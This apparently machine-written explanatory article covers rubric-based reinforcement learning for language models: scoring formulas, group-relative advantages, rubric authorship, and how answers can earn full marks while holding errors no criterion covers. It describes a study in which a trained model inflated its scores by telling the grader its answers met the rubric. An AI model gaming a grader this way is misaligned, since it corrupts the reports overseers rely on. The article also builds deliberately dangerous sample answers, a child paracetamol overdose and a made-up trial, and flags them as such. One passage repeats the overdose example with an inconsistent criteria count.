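# False claims, unsafe advice and invented citations in answers that satisfy every rubric criterion

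## How does a rubric turn a written answer into a reward?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single right answer, such as giving medical advice, explaining science or drafting a report. For each task, an expert or another language model writes a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer should contain and avoid. A grading model then reads each answer and marks every item as met or not met, and a short formula turns the marks into one number, the reward. Training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

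In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a procedure outside the model assigns the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how the reward is assigned. In mathematics, a program can compare the final result with the known solution, and in programming, it can run the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and much of the recent progress in models' mathematical and coding ability has come from it.

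### Questions without an answer key

A patient might write that, some weeks after ankle surgery, his foot turns red whenever he puts it on the floor. A program can't grade a reply by comparing it with a stored solution, because thousands of different replies would be good. A good reply has to identify the likely cause, list the warning signs, leave out irrelevant details and not frighten him needlessly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and quality of reasoning as qualities that matter simultaneously in such answers.

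Before rubrics, the usual workaround was a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Asking a strong language model for a mark out of ten avoids collecting comparisons, but nobody can see what the mark stands for.

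A rubric breaks that overall judgment into a list of criteria for one prompt, each weighted by importance. A constitution, by contrast, is a fixed set of general principles that applies to every prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a rubric as such principles made specific to a known question. This specificity seems to matter. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on one generic list for all prompts (the answer is concise, the answer contains correct information), it did worse than models they trained on lists specific to each prompt. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that also adds rubrics to tasks that have an answer key, in order to grade the reasoning as well as the result.

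### The scoring rule

Gunjal and colleagues give a medical example from their training data. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a standard formula to calculate a dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, the unit of dose), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The table gives the seven criteria in shortened form, with marks for two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and shows the calculation, while Answer B recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning.

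| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | not met | not met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the adjusted dose | 3 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | met | met |
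| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | not met | not met |
| Gives only the full dose, without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 | not met | met |

The grader is the language model that fills in the marks. It returns 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it does not. Leaving the last row aside for a moment, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

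where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *m* its mark. In words: add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the weights of all of them. The result, the weighted share of criteria met, is called rubric coverage (or rubric recall). Answer A meets criteria worth 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 16 points out of 22 and scores 0.73. Answer B collects 8 points and scores 0.36. Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is a special case of this rule, a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

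The last row needs separate treatment because it describes something bad. Putting −1 into the formula would reduce the denominator to 21, so a perfect answer would score 22/21, which is more than full marks. There are several ways to avoid this.

HealthBench, the medical test that the field uses most, subtracts the penalty from the points earned and divides by the positive points only, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out. Answer A stays at 16/22. Answer B falls to 7/22, or 0.32, and an answer with enough penalties can go below zero. Mahmoud and colleagues write the training reward so that it always lies between 0 and 1, by paying out the size of the weight whenever the answer *avoids* the bad behaviour:

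$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i m_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|(1-m_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Now A has 17 of 23 points (0.74) and B has 8 of 23 (0.35). Oddly, a blank answer earns a point in this version for not giving the dangerous dose.

Gunjal and colleagues get a similar result by rewording the criteria. In their experiments a "pitfall" is phrased positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that meeting it adds to the score. They also replaced the printed numbers with one value per category, giving 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to a pitfall. In the bicarbonate rubric, this raises the pitfall's share of the total from about 4% (1 point in 23) to 17% (0.9 in 5.3). So under the same list of criteria, a dangerous omission can lower the score very little or fairly heavily, depending on category values that few readers of a results section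 will look at.

It is doubtful that penalties written by models help at all. Gunjal and colleagues' trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without the pitfall criteria. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a higher score on the same benchmark without penalties (66.2) than with them (63.2). They attributed the difference to graders being inaccurate on negative criteria, and kept only positive weights. Mahmoud and colleagues then took their rubrics from RubricHub, so the negative half of their formula had no effect in their main training runs.

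Some groups drop the weights. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, uses the plain fraction of criteria met. Gunjal and colleagues tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10, which they call implicit aggregation. This gave their strongest results, including the headline relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over a model trained on plain marks out of ten. Li and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues use the explicit sum, so the arithmetic above applies to them.

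### Comparing answers within a group

A reward of 0.74 means little on its own, because it could be the model's worst score on an easy prompt or its best on a hard one. Most of these experiments account for this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each is scored. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage.

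We can score four answers to the bicarbonate question with the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues. Answers A and B are the same as before. Answer C resembles A but does not lay out the calculation, so it gets 14 points. Answer D has the same marks as A.

| Answer | Points out of 23 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 0.74 | +0.82 |
| B | 8 | 0.35 | −1.63 |
| C | 14 | 0.61 | 0 |
| D | 17 | 0.74 | +0.82 |

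The average is 14 points. Training makes A and D more likely and B less likely, while C has no effect because its score equals the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, similarly describes the model as becoming more like the answers with good marks and less like the others. The algorithm repeats this over thousands of prompts, each time using new answers from the updated model.

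Because of the subtraction, every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that prompt, however good or bad the answers are. If all the answers are poor, training still pushes the model towards the least poor one. Anything the answers have in common cancels out, since only differences in reward within the group carry information. DeepSeekMath assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, so the algorithm cannot separately reinforce the good sentences and discourage the bad ones. It can only distinguish them statistically, over many groups in which some answers have a feature and others lack it, and only if the feature changes the reward.

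GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself, which restrains good and bad changes alike. The strength of this penalty varies between experiments, as does the group size, which is the number of answers sampled per question. DeepSeekMath sampled 64, Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues each sampled 16, and Li and colleagues sampled 8. Li and colleagues also used a related algorithm called DAPO and switched the drift penalty off, though they did penalize answers that ran too long.

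### Who wrote the criteria

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025 to evaluate finished models, set the pattern for later rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, and the conversations themselves came largely from language models. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, and an answer can make up for one serious omission by collecting enough smaller points elsewhere. The work took 11 months, which *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites to show how hard it is to produce criteria this way in quantity.

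Rubrics as Rewards, from the data company Scale AI, turned the idea into a training method in July 2025. Training needs far more prompts than a test does, so Gunjal and colleagues had models write the criteria. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. The model writing the criteria saw a reference answer for each prompt, as a stand-in for an expert. Some reference answers give much more guidance than others. One of the published science examples asks about the solubility of boric acid, and its reference answer says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. That supports one of the rubric's seven criteria, and o3-mini must have drawn the other six from the question and its own knowledge. The question also contains the word "immulcifiers", apparently a mistake for "emulsifiers".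 The rubric repeats the mistake and offers 4 points to any answer that explains how immulcifiers affect solubility.

RubricHub, which Li and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto published in January 2026, applies the same approach on a larger scale, with about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft criteria from reference answers, and a merging step combines the drafts. A model then compares two answers that score well and adds stricter criteria to tell excellent from exceptional. The red-foot question above comes from this collection, and its rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Most are sensible, but some of the last ones, which look like products of the step that adds stricter criteria, are odd. One gives 10 points for the exact phrase "dependent rubor" with a definition,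 as many as for the list of symptoms that need urgent care. Another gives 8 points for a closing disclaimer that contains the words "I am an AI assistant". Nearly all 30 criteria reward the answer for including something, an imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues later measured across the collection.

Li and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 that OpenAI had published for GPT-5. This result helps explain why the method spread.

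Among these studies, only Gunjal and colleagues directly compared criteria written by physicians with criteria written by models. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' criteria, 35.9% with model-written criteria that used a reference answer, and 32.0% with model-written criteria that did not. These results suggest that having a reference answer matters more than whether a physician or a model writes the criteria. But the score itself measured how well answers covered a rubric, so the comparison cannot show whether physicians and models differ in what they leave out of their criteria.

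Training on expert criteria alone is rarer. *Autorubric* (2026) did this with 402 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. Coverage on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a small gain on a small set that was also used to pick the best version of the model. Of the 81 held-out answers, 21 had full marks before training and 30 had them afterwards. Full marks are therefore common on short rubrics, and an answer that has them cannot earn a higher reward.

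Experiments on errors outside the rubric often combine model-written and human-written criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, trained on RubricHub's model-written criteria and checked the results on HealthBench's physician-written ones.

Answers A and D had the same marks. Suppose D is A with one more sentence, telling the patient that he can skip the drip and drink baking soda dissolved in water at home. The advice is dangerous, and none of the seven criteria mentions it. If the grader marks only what the criteria name, A and D receive the same reward and the same advantage of +0.82, so training makes the baking soda advice more likely along with the correct dose. A false claim, an unsafe recommendation or an invented citation that no criterion mentions is an unlisted error, and the formula has no term for it.

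## Can an answer meet every criterion and still be wrong?

An answer can meet every criterion and still contain errors like the advice to drink baking soda in Answer D, which scored 0.74. The example below shows this with an invented prompt, a short rubric and a few answers, also invented, that are small enough to check by hand.

### Two answers with full marks

A mother writes that her four-year-old son weighs 16 kg and has had a temperature of 38.6 °C since the morning. He is drinking and playing as usual, and she asks what to do. The rubric has five criteria.

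| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that such a fever usually comes from a viral infection and is not harmful in itself | 4 |
| Names paracetamol or ibuprofen as a way to relieve discomfort | 5 |
| Advises frequent drinks | 4 |
| Lists at least three warning signs that call for urgent care | 6 |
| Recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days | 3 |

Here is a sound answer:

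> A fever like this usually comes from a viral infection and is not harmful in itself. Offer him drinks often. If he seems uncomfortable, you can give him 240 mg of paracetamol (15 mg for each kilogram he weighs), at least four hours apart and no more than four times in 24 hours. Get urgent help if he is hard to wake, struggles to breathe or develops a rash that does not fade when you press a glass against it. See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days.

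The other answer, which I will call the overdose answer, is identical except for the advice on paracetamol:

An answer can meet every criterion and still be wrong. Suppose a rubric for advice about a child's fever asks for a dose, how often to give it, and a supporting study. This invented answer would satisfy all three criteria: "If he seems uncomfortable, you can give him 1,000 mg of paracetamol every four hours. A 2019 trial with 4,000 children found that this dose ends a fever a day sooner." The advice is dangerous because it allows up to 6,000 mg a day, which exceeds even the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg, and the trial is made up.

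Both answers meet all five criteria and score 1.0, with 22 of 22 points. The overdose answer recommends an adult's dose, which comes to 6,000 mg over a day. That is more than six times the limit in the sound answer and could destroy the boy's liver. The trial does not exist. The grader has made no mistake, because the second criterion requires only that an answer name paracetamol, and the overdose answer does.

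To separate the two, the rubric would have needed one criterion about the dose, such as that any paracetamol the answer recommends is at most 15 mg per kilogram per dose and four doses a day, and another about sources, such as that every study the answer cites exists. But its writer would have had to foresee that an answer might state a dose and cite a trial, although a good answer could do without either. A single broad condition could cover both. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about brain scans, an answer passes only if it covers the required facts, avoids clinically important contradictions and adds no unsupported claim that would change the interpretation. The fever rubric has no condition like the last one.

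*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of answers. One contains a safe instruction, and in the other the researchers planted a dose a hundred times too high. The same grader, using the same rubric, gave the two answers indistinguishable scores.

### Telling unlisted errors from other faults

An error is unlisted, meaning that no criterion covers it, if correcting it should not change any mark. The overdose is unlisted because the sound answer meets the same five criteria.

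A grader error is a wrong mark on a criterion in the rubric. A grader might mark the fourth criterion, which requires three warning signs, as met when the answer lists only two. A more careful grader would avoid that mistake. But even the most careful grader would give the overdose answer 1.0 if it marked only what the criteria cover, and some groups require graders to do that. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), for example, forbids its judge to add criteria.

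Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish grader errors, which they call "verifier failure", from "rubric-design limitations", where the rubric leaves out things that matter. To measure grader errors, they compared the marks of possible training graders with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 10.3% of its marks, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8%. They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match. All three are errors in judging criteria that the rubric contains. The panel's marks are a better reference than the training grader's, but they can also be wrong because the panel consists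 of language models.

The fever answer could leave out useful information, such as a warning to the mother that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and still meet all five criteria. Farrow and colleagues include omission among their thirteen types of medical hallucination. It is better treated separately in this section because rubric writers can address an omission by adding an item to the list of required content, which they are good at doing.

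Omissions from rubrics seem to be common. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, asked five language models to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria, or about two per conversation. By majority vote, 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for some requirement that the prompt implied. This figure counts missing requirements, not false statements that no criterion covers. It is also uncertain, because the models had only slight to fair agreement on which items were flawed (an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 across the types of flaw, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more closely on whether an answer met a given criterion (0.74 to 0.88).

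Padding is content that is true but useless, such as three paragraphs on how thermometers work. It wastes the mother's time but does her no other harm. Some rubrics penalize it. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for finance and law, gives the example of a criterion that penalizes an answer for discussing a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the question. Some studies define precision as the share of content that is both correct and necessary, so padding can lower precision without adding any false claims.

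### Hard cases

The overdose is unlisted even though it appears in the sentence that earns 5 points for naming paracetamol, because the criterion requires only the name. If the criterion were "recommends a suitable dose of paracetamol", the answer would fail it, and marking it as met would be a grader error. If the criterion were vaguer, such as "gives appropriate advice about medicines", two careful graders could disagree about whether it covers the dose, and then nobody could say whether the overdose was unlisted or the grader had made an error.

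The same thing happens with more precise criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues reproduce a rubric item that requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. An answer could state this, then falsely conclude that anaemia in pregnancy never needs treatment, and it would still meet the criterion.

A catch-all criterion elsewhere in the same collection requires that the answer contain no medically incorrect statements. If the fever rubric included that criterion, it would cover the overdose, and a grader who missed the overdose would be making an error. Any count of errors that no criterion covers therefore depends on how the rubric writers phrased their criteria.

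The added line may not change much in practice. If it has a weight of 3 and the grader spots the error, the overdose answer scores 22 of 25 points (0.88), which is still higher than the 19 of 25 (0.76) for a sound answer that omits the warning signs. The grader also has to find the error without help, and tests with planted errors suggest that graders often fail to do so.

Sometimes the criterion itself is wrong. The rubric that offered points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers" is a harmless example. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which compares expert-written rubrics for financial research with automatically generated ones, reports errors in the expert rubric for three of 45 questions. One question, about the restaurant chain Shake Shack, involves restaurant-level profit, which excludes pre-opening and administrative expenses, but the expert rubric included changes in both. In another,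 about Tesla, the rubric gave a fourth-quarter figure that an analyst identified as the third-quarter figure.

When a criterion itself contains a mistake, an answer has to repeat the mistake to get full marks, and a correct answer loses points. This differs from a grader error, because the grader marks the criterion as written, and from an unlisted error, because the criterion covers the point that is wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a catalogue of rubric flaws, also separates criteria that "embed incorrect assumptions" from criteria that are missing. Dixit and Hosseini's five models placed 55.9% of the HealthBench Professional criteria in the category that includes such assumptions. That category also includes criteria that are merely too strict, so the number of false ones is unknown.

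Experts can find a false criterion by reading the rubric. For PRBench, an independent expert marked each finished criterion as "agree" or "disagree". This kind of check does not identify missing criteria.

### Why lists leave mistakes out

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that one can list what an answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways it might mislead, wander or be subtly false. This is the basic reason rubrics omit errors, but it needs some refinement, because a single criterion can exclude any number of wrong values. "The dose is between 10 and 15 mg per kilogram" rules out 1,000 mg and every other overdose for this boy, so the number of possible mistakes is not an obstacle by itself.

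A rubric writer doesn't know which subjects an answer will bring up. An answer to the mother might recommend an ice bath, aspirin (which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in feverish children) or leftover antibiotics. A writer who excluded all of these would still miss a herbal remedy recommended in another answer. Farrow and colleagues similarly found that benchmark rubrics often cover predictable errors, such as a wrong treatment or telling a seriously ill patient to wait. Wrong doses, wrong thresholds and added claims are harder to list in advance.

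The way people produce rubrics makes this worse. The models that wrote criteria for Li and colleagues worked from good answers. These contain few of the mistakes that a small model will make halfway through training, so nothing in the procedure draws attention to those mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues do ask for negative criteria to catch "frequent or high-risk errors", a sensible but much narrower goal than catching errors in general. Experts who write rubrics by hand face the same limit. PRBench lets them assign between −8 and −10 points to an error that makes an answer invalid, harmful or unethical, but they can only penalise errors they anticipate.

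Lists of errors probably work better when the subject is narrow. BrainTRACE describes a few recurring kinds of failure: the answer confuses left and right, reverses the direction of a change, names the wrong part of the brain, cites the wrong scan date or draws an unsupported conclusion about the disease. Someone who knows radiology can list most of these beforehand. Errors in an answer to a worried parent's question aren't limited to a few kinds, so they are harder to list.

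### How much of a rubric concerns mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the imbalance in May 2026. They had a language model classify all 12,956 rubric items for 500 RubricHub prompts by what each item requires the grader to check. They then classified HealthBench's physician-written criteria in the same way. A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, while an absence-based criterion rewards it for avoiding something. The table gives each category's share of the total weight, with shortened examples from the RubricHub classification.

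| What the item checks | Example | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | Discusses treatment options for a condition | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Several named items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| A specific statement | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| A safety disclaimer | Advises consulting a healthcare provider before acting | 8.4% | 18.6% |
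| Style and communication | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| A constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
| Other | | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Only the verified-correctness items, which carry 3.6% of the weight in RubricHub, require the grader to judge whether the answer is true in general. Constraints usually cover one particular mistake. For example, HealthBench has a constraint for answers that list a hormonal contraceptive under a non-hormonal heading. It would catch that mistake every time, but it wouldn't catch any others.

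An answer can still lose some of the 90.2% through errors. If it contradicts a required statement, it fails the criterion for that statement, so half of RubricHub's weight protects against errors about the facts in those criteria, but not against errors in the answer's other claims.

The percentages are approximate, because a model did the sorting and some results look odd. For instance, the HealthBench example for style is "Non-health professionals in this context have low health literacy", which describes readers and requires nothing of the answer.

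Another count shows a similar but smaller imbalance. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, of which 28,962 describe content to show and 12,218 describe content to avoid. Content to avoid therefore makes up about 30%, compared with 22.5% in the classification by Mahmoud and colleagues. One reason for the difference is that the first figure counts criteria and the second adds up their weights. Another may be that a negative criterion often penalizes an omission, so an answer avoids the penalty by including something. For example, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench criterion that subtracts 5 points if an answer about neck pain does *not* advise seeking help when symptoms get worse.

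Some expert rubrics are more balanced. In MentalHealthBench, a set of conversations about mental health, Dixit and Hosseini count 39% of the 5,262 criteria as penalties. So the 90% figure reflects how one collection was made, and other rubrics can differ.

### When every answer has full marks

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the mother's question, and seven are sound while one recommends the overdose. If all eight score 1.0, every advantage is zero, so training on this prompt doesn't make the model less likely to recommend the overdose.

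Training can do more harm when some sound answers lose marks than when every answer gets full marks. In a group of four, the overdose answer and one sound answer might score 1.0, while two other sound answers omit the advice about three days and score 19 of 22, or 0.86. GRPO then gives the first two answers an advantage of +1 each and the other two −1 each. Training makes the overdose answer more likely and two safe answers less likely because of a criterion unrelated to the dose.

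Wang and colleagues, at New York University and Meta, studied how best to prepare a small model for rubric training. In one run, the model first learned to imitate answers by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize its score. It then went through reinforcement learning on science questions from RubricHub, with a group of eight answers per prompt and Qwen3-32B as the grader. After 600 steps, all eight answers had received full credit in 41.2% of the groups. The rubric score could not separate the answers in those groups, though length penalties and other reward terms still could.

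Much of this credit was undeserved, because the model had learned to tell the grader that its answers were good. One answer to a request for a physics derivation scored 1.0 while claiming to be at least 7,000 words long, cover the full derivation and meet the rubric criteria. Wang and colleagues searched 4,096 answers from this stage for such phrases and flagged 3,082 of them. They then had Qwen3-32B mark the flagged answers again, telling it to ignore such claims and quote the text that supported each mark. The average score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

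Wang and colleagues do not report how many groups got full marks because of grader error, but some must have if the 41.2% refers to the 512 groups of eight that make up the 4,096 answers. If every answer in the full-mark groups kept full marks, those answers alone would contribute 0.412 to the average, which is more than the overall average of 0.404. The other answers could not lower the total, because the rubrics have only positive weights and no answer can score below zero. The share due to grader error is probably much larger than the minimum this implies, which would require every other answer to score zero.

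A model can score high without this trick. In a parallel run, the model first learned to match the larger model's word-by-word predictions on drafts it had written itself, and only 1.7% of its answers contained the suspicious phrases. Regrading lowered its average score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. But regrading checked whether the answers contained the required content, not whether they were true. The study also used GPT-4o-mini as a second grader, with instructions not to penalize hallucinations or ordinary mistakes.

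Answers also reach full marks more easily on short rubrics, like those in Autorubric, than on the 30-item rubric for the red foot.

### What experts have checked

The direct way to measure how often full-mark answers are wrong would be to have physicians check a few hundred of them for errors without seeing the rubric. No such audit appears to exist. Physicians have graded many answers, but only one criterion at a time. *Does the Citation Matter?* describes HealthBench's file for checking graders, which contains 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 answers, all against 34 standard criteria. A physician grading this way cannot record that a dose was wrong unless one of the 34 criteria covers it.

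Farrow and colleagues come nearest. Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 pairs of HealthBench answers, each an original and a copy with one planted error. Two reviewers judged each pair independently, and in 80.3% of the reviews they concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Much of the disagreement concerned invented evidence and overconfidence, which affect how much a reader trusts the advice more than they affect the advice itself. Judged by its effect on the advice, the invented trial in the answer to the mother is less serious than the overdose, although it might persuade her to give the overdose.

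This review shows that the kinds of errors rubrics miss can matter to patients. It cannot show how often they occur, because the researchers inserted them into existing answers. OpenAI's o3 wrote those answers and scored 0.61 on the sampled questions, so they also fell short of full marks.

High-scoring answers do contain errors that models make unprompted. *NPCBench* (2026) tests models on nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, with rubrics that include criteria for major and minor errors. GPT-5.1 had the highest score on its 103 consultation questions, 58.4, and the grader found a major error in 14.6% of its answers and a minor one in 40.8%. Sound advice and unsafe recommendations often appeared in the same answer. The rubrics already had criteria to catch these errors, and the grader agreed with physicians on only 70.5% of criteria in the larger of two checks. The result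 still shows that a model can have the best rubric score and regularly make serious mistakes.

The claim that an answer can earn full marks and still contain an error no criterion covers therefore rests on argument and constructed examples. Empirical studies mostly measure answers that meet only part of their rubrics. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader, the model met 29.2% of the rubric weight before training and 42.7% after. An error in such an answer can also fall outside every criterion, as the overdose did, regardless of the total score.

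## What is the grader told to check, and does it react to errors that no criterion names?

A grader that marks only what the criteria cover gives the overdose answer full marks. But the graders in these studies are language models that have some medical knowledge, so one might detect the overdose and mark the answer down anyway. Whether it can depends on its instructions and the required format of its reply.

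### A grading prompt, step by step

Mahmoud and colleagues publish the prompt they used to grade answers in their medical and science runs. The training grader and the three stronger models that check its marks receive the same prompt. It gives the grader the role of an expert evaluator who reads a question, including any earlier conversation, and an answer, then judges the answer against each rubric item. The grader judges all the items in one call.

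For each criterion, the grader returns a short explanation and a true or false value for whether the answer meets it. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them. But if a criterion gives examples with words like "such as" or "including", the answer need not contain every example. An answer that mentions only LED bulbs therefore meets a criterion about practical ways to save electricity "such as" a lower thermostat, LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices.

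The prompt then gives sample gradings of a similar criterion, in which the answer "Leave all the lights on overnight" fails and an answer that recommends LED bulbs and unplugging devices passes. Neither sample covers an answer that recommends LED bulbs in one sentence and leaving the lights on in the next. Such an answer should pass under a literal reading of the criterion, because it does suggest a practical way to save electricity. The overdose answer likewise names paracetamol, as its criterion requires, and then gives a dangerous dose.

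The prompt has a separate instruction for criteria with negative points, which describe bad behaviour such as being too wordy. The grader must report "whether the criteria is met, and not whether the response is good or not". Without this, a grader might return "true" for a concise answer, meaning that the answer is fine, and the formula would deduct points. The instruction fits the rest of the prompt, in which the grader returns only its entries for the rubric items.

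This format has no place to record an unlisted error. A grader that notices the overdose can mention it in the explanation for the paracetamol item, but the formula uses only the true-or-false values, and the correct value for that item is true. The grader could lower the score only by incorrectly returning false for a criterion that the answer meets.

The instructions mention no reference answer, medical source or search tool. For most criteria the grader doesn't need any of these, because the criterion states the fact and the grader only has to look for it in the answer. One of the samples does require a judgment about truth. Its criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", and the answer explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, which any current model can confirm from memory. The grader would also have to rely on memory for the maximum dose of a drug for a 16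 kg child, which is harder. The rubric's writer may have worked from a reference answer that contained the right dose, but the grader sees that dose only if a criterion repeats it.

The training grader in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training with the small open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, has even less room to report an error that no criterion names. It receives the question, the answer and the weighted criteria, and returns only true or false for each criterion. The prompt forbids explanations, so this grader could not mention the dose.

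### One criterion at a time, the whole list, or a single mark

HealthBench's template has the grader judge one criterion per call, so a grader checking whether the answer names paracetamol is not shown the other criteria. This is practical for a test that grades each answer once, but training involves far more grading. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 12,519 medical training prompts and went through the data five times, which comes to about a million answers. The 500 rubrics they classified had 26 criteria on average, so grading each criterion separately would take roughly 26 million calls instead of one million.

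Grading each criterion in a separate call seems to gain little accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with experts' pass-or-fail marks on 100 medical prompts, about 3,200 marks in all, and found that separate calls changed the agreement by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the experts marked the same criteria, so this comparison cannot show which design reacts more to errors that no criterion names. In principle neither should react more, since both add up the same true-or-false values.

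In implicit aggregation, which Gunjal and colleagues tried, the grader gives a single mark from 1 to 10. The grader can take points off for the overdose without misreporting any criterion, although nothing requires it to. As with any mark out of ten, the result doesn't show which fault lowered it.

A single pass-or-fail verdict can also be too coarse to train on. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a variant in which a model rewrites the whole checklist as one description, and the grader passes or fails each answer on it. In 63 to 66% of the sampled groups, all the answers received the same reward, so the model being trained learned nothing from those groups. A ten-step scale should produce fewer ties, but the study gives no comparable figure for it.

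*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and narrows what the grader may decide. It trains a model that answers questions about images. Where a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model only copies the value out of the answer, and a program compares it with the right one. The language model never sees the right value, because it might copy that instead. It doesn't see the image either, because it might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never stated it. For criteria that a program can't check, a language model judges the answer using a written reference for each one.

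This should reduce grader errors considerably. If the fever rubric had a criterion for the dose, the extractor would copy out 1,000 mg, and the program would reject it without any medical knowledge. But the rubric has no such criterion, so the extractor would skip the dose. The only faults that Yu and colleagues penalize whatever the rubric contains are mechanical ones, such as excessive length, endless repetition or mixing languages.

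### Altering answers and grading them again

A grader may not follow its instructions exactly, so its design alone doesn't show whether unlisted errors affect the score. This can be tested by changing an answer in a known way and grading it again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test on the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases, before any rubric training. The researchers altered each answer in several ways that imitate what trained models do, and recorded the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

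They repeated the test with different ways of turning the grader's judgments into a reward. The table shows results for the usual weighted sum, the same sum with one extra criterion (the answer should address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking), and the single mark from 1 to 10.

| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | Sum with the extra criterion | Single mark |
|---|---|---|---|
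| Reword it, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.6 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

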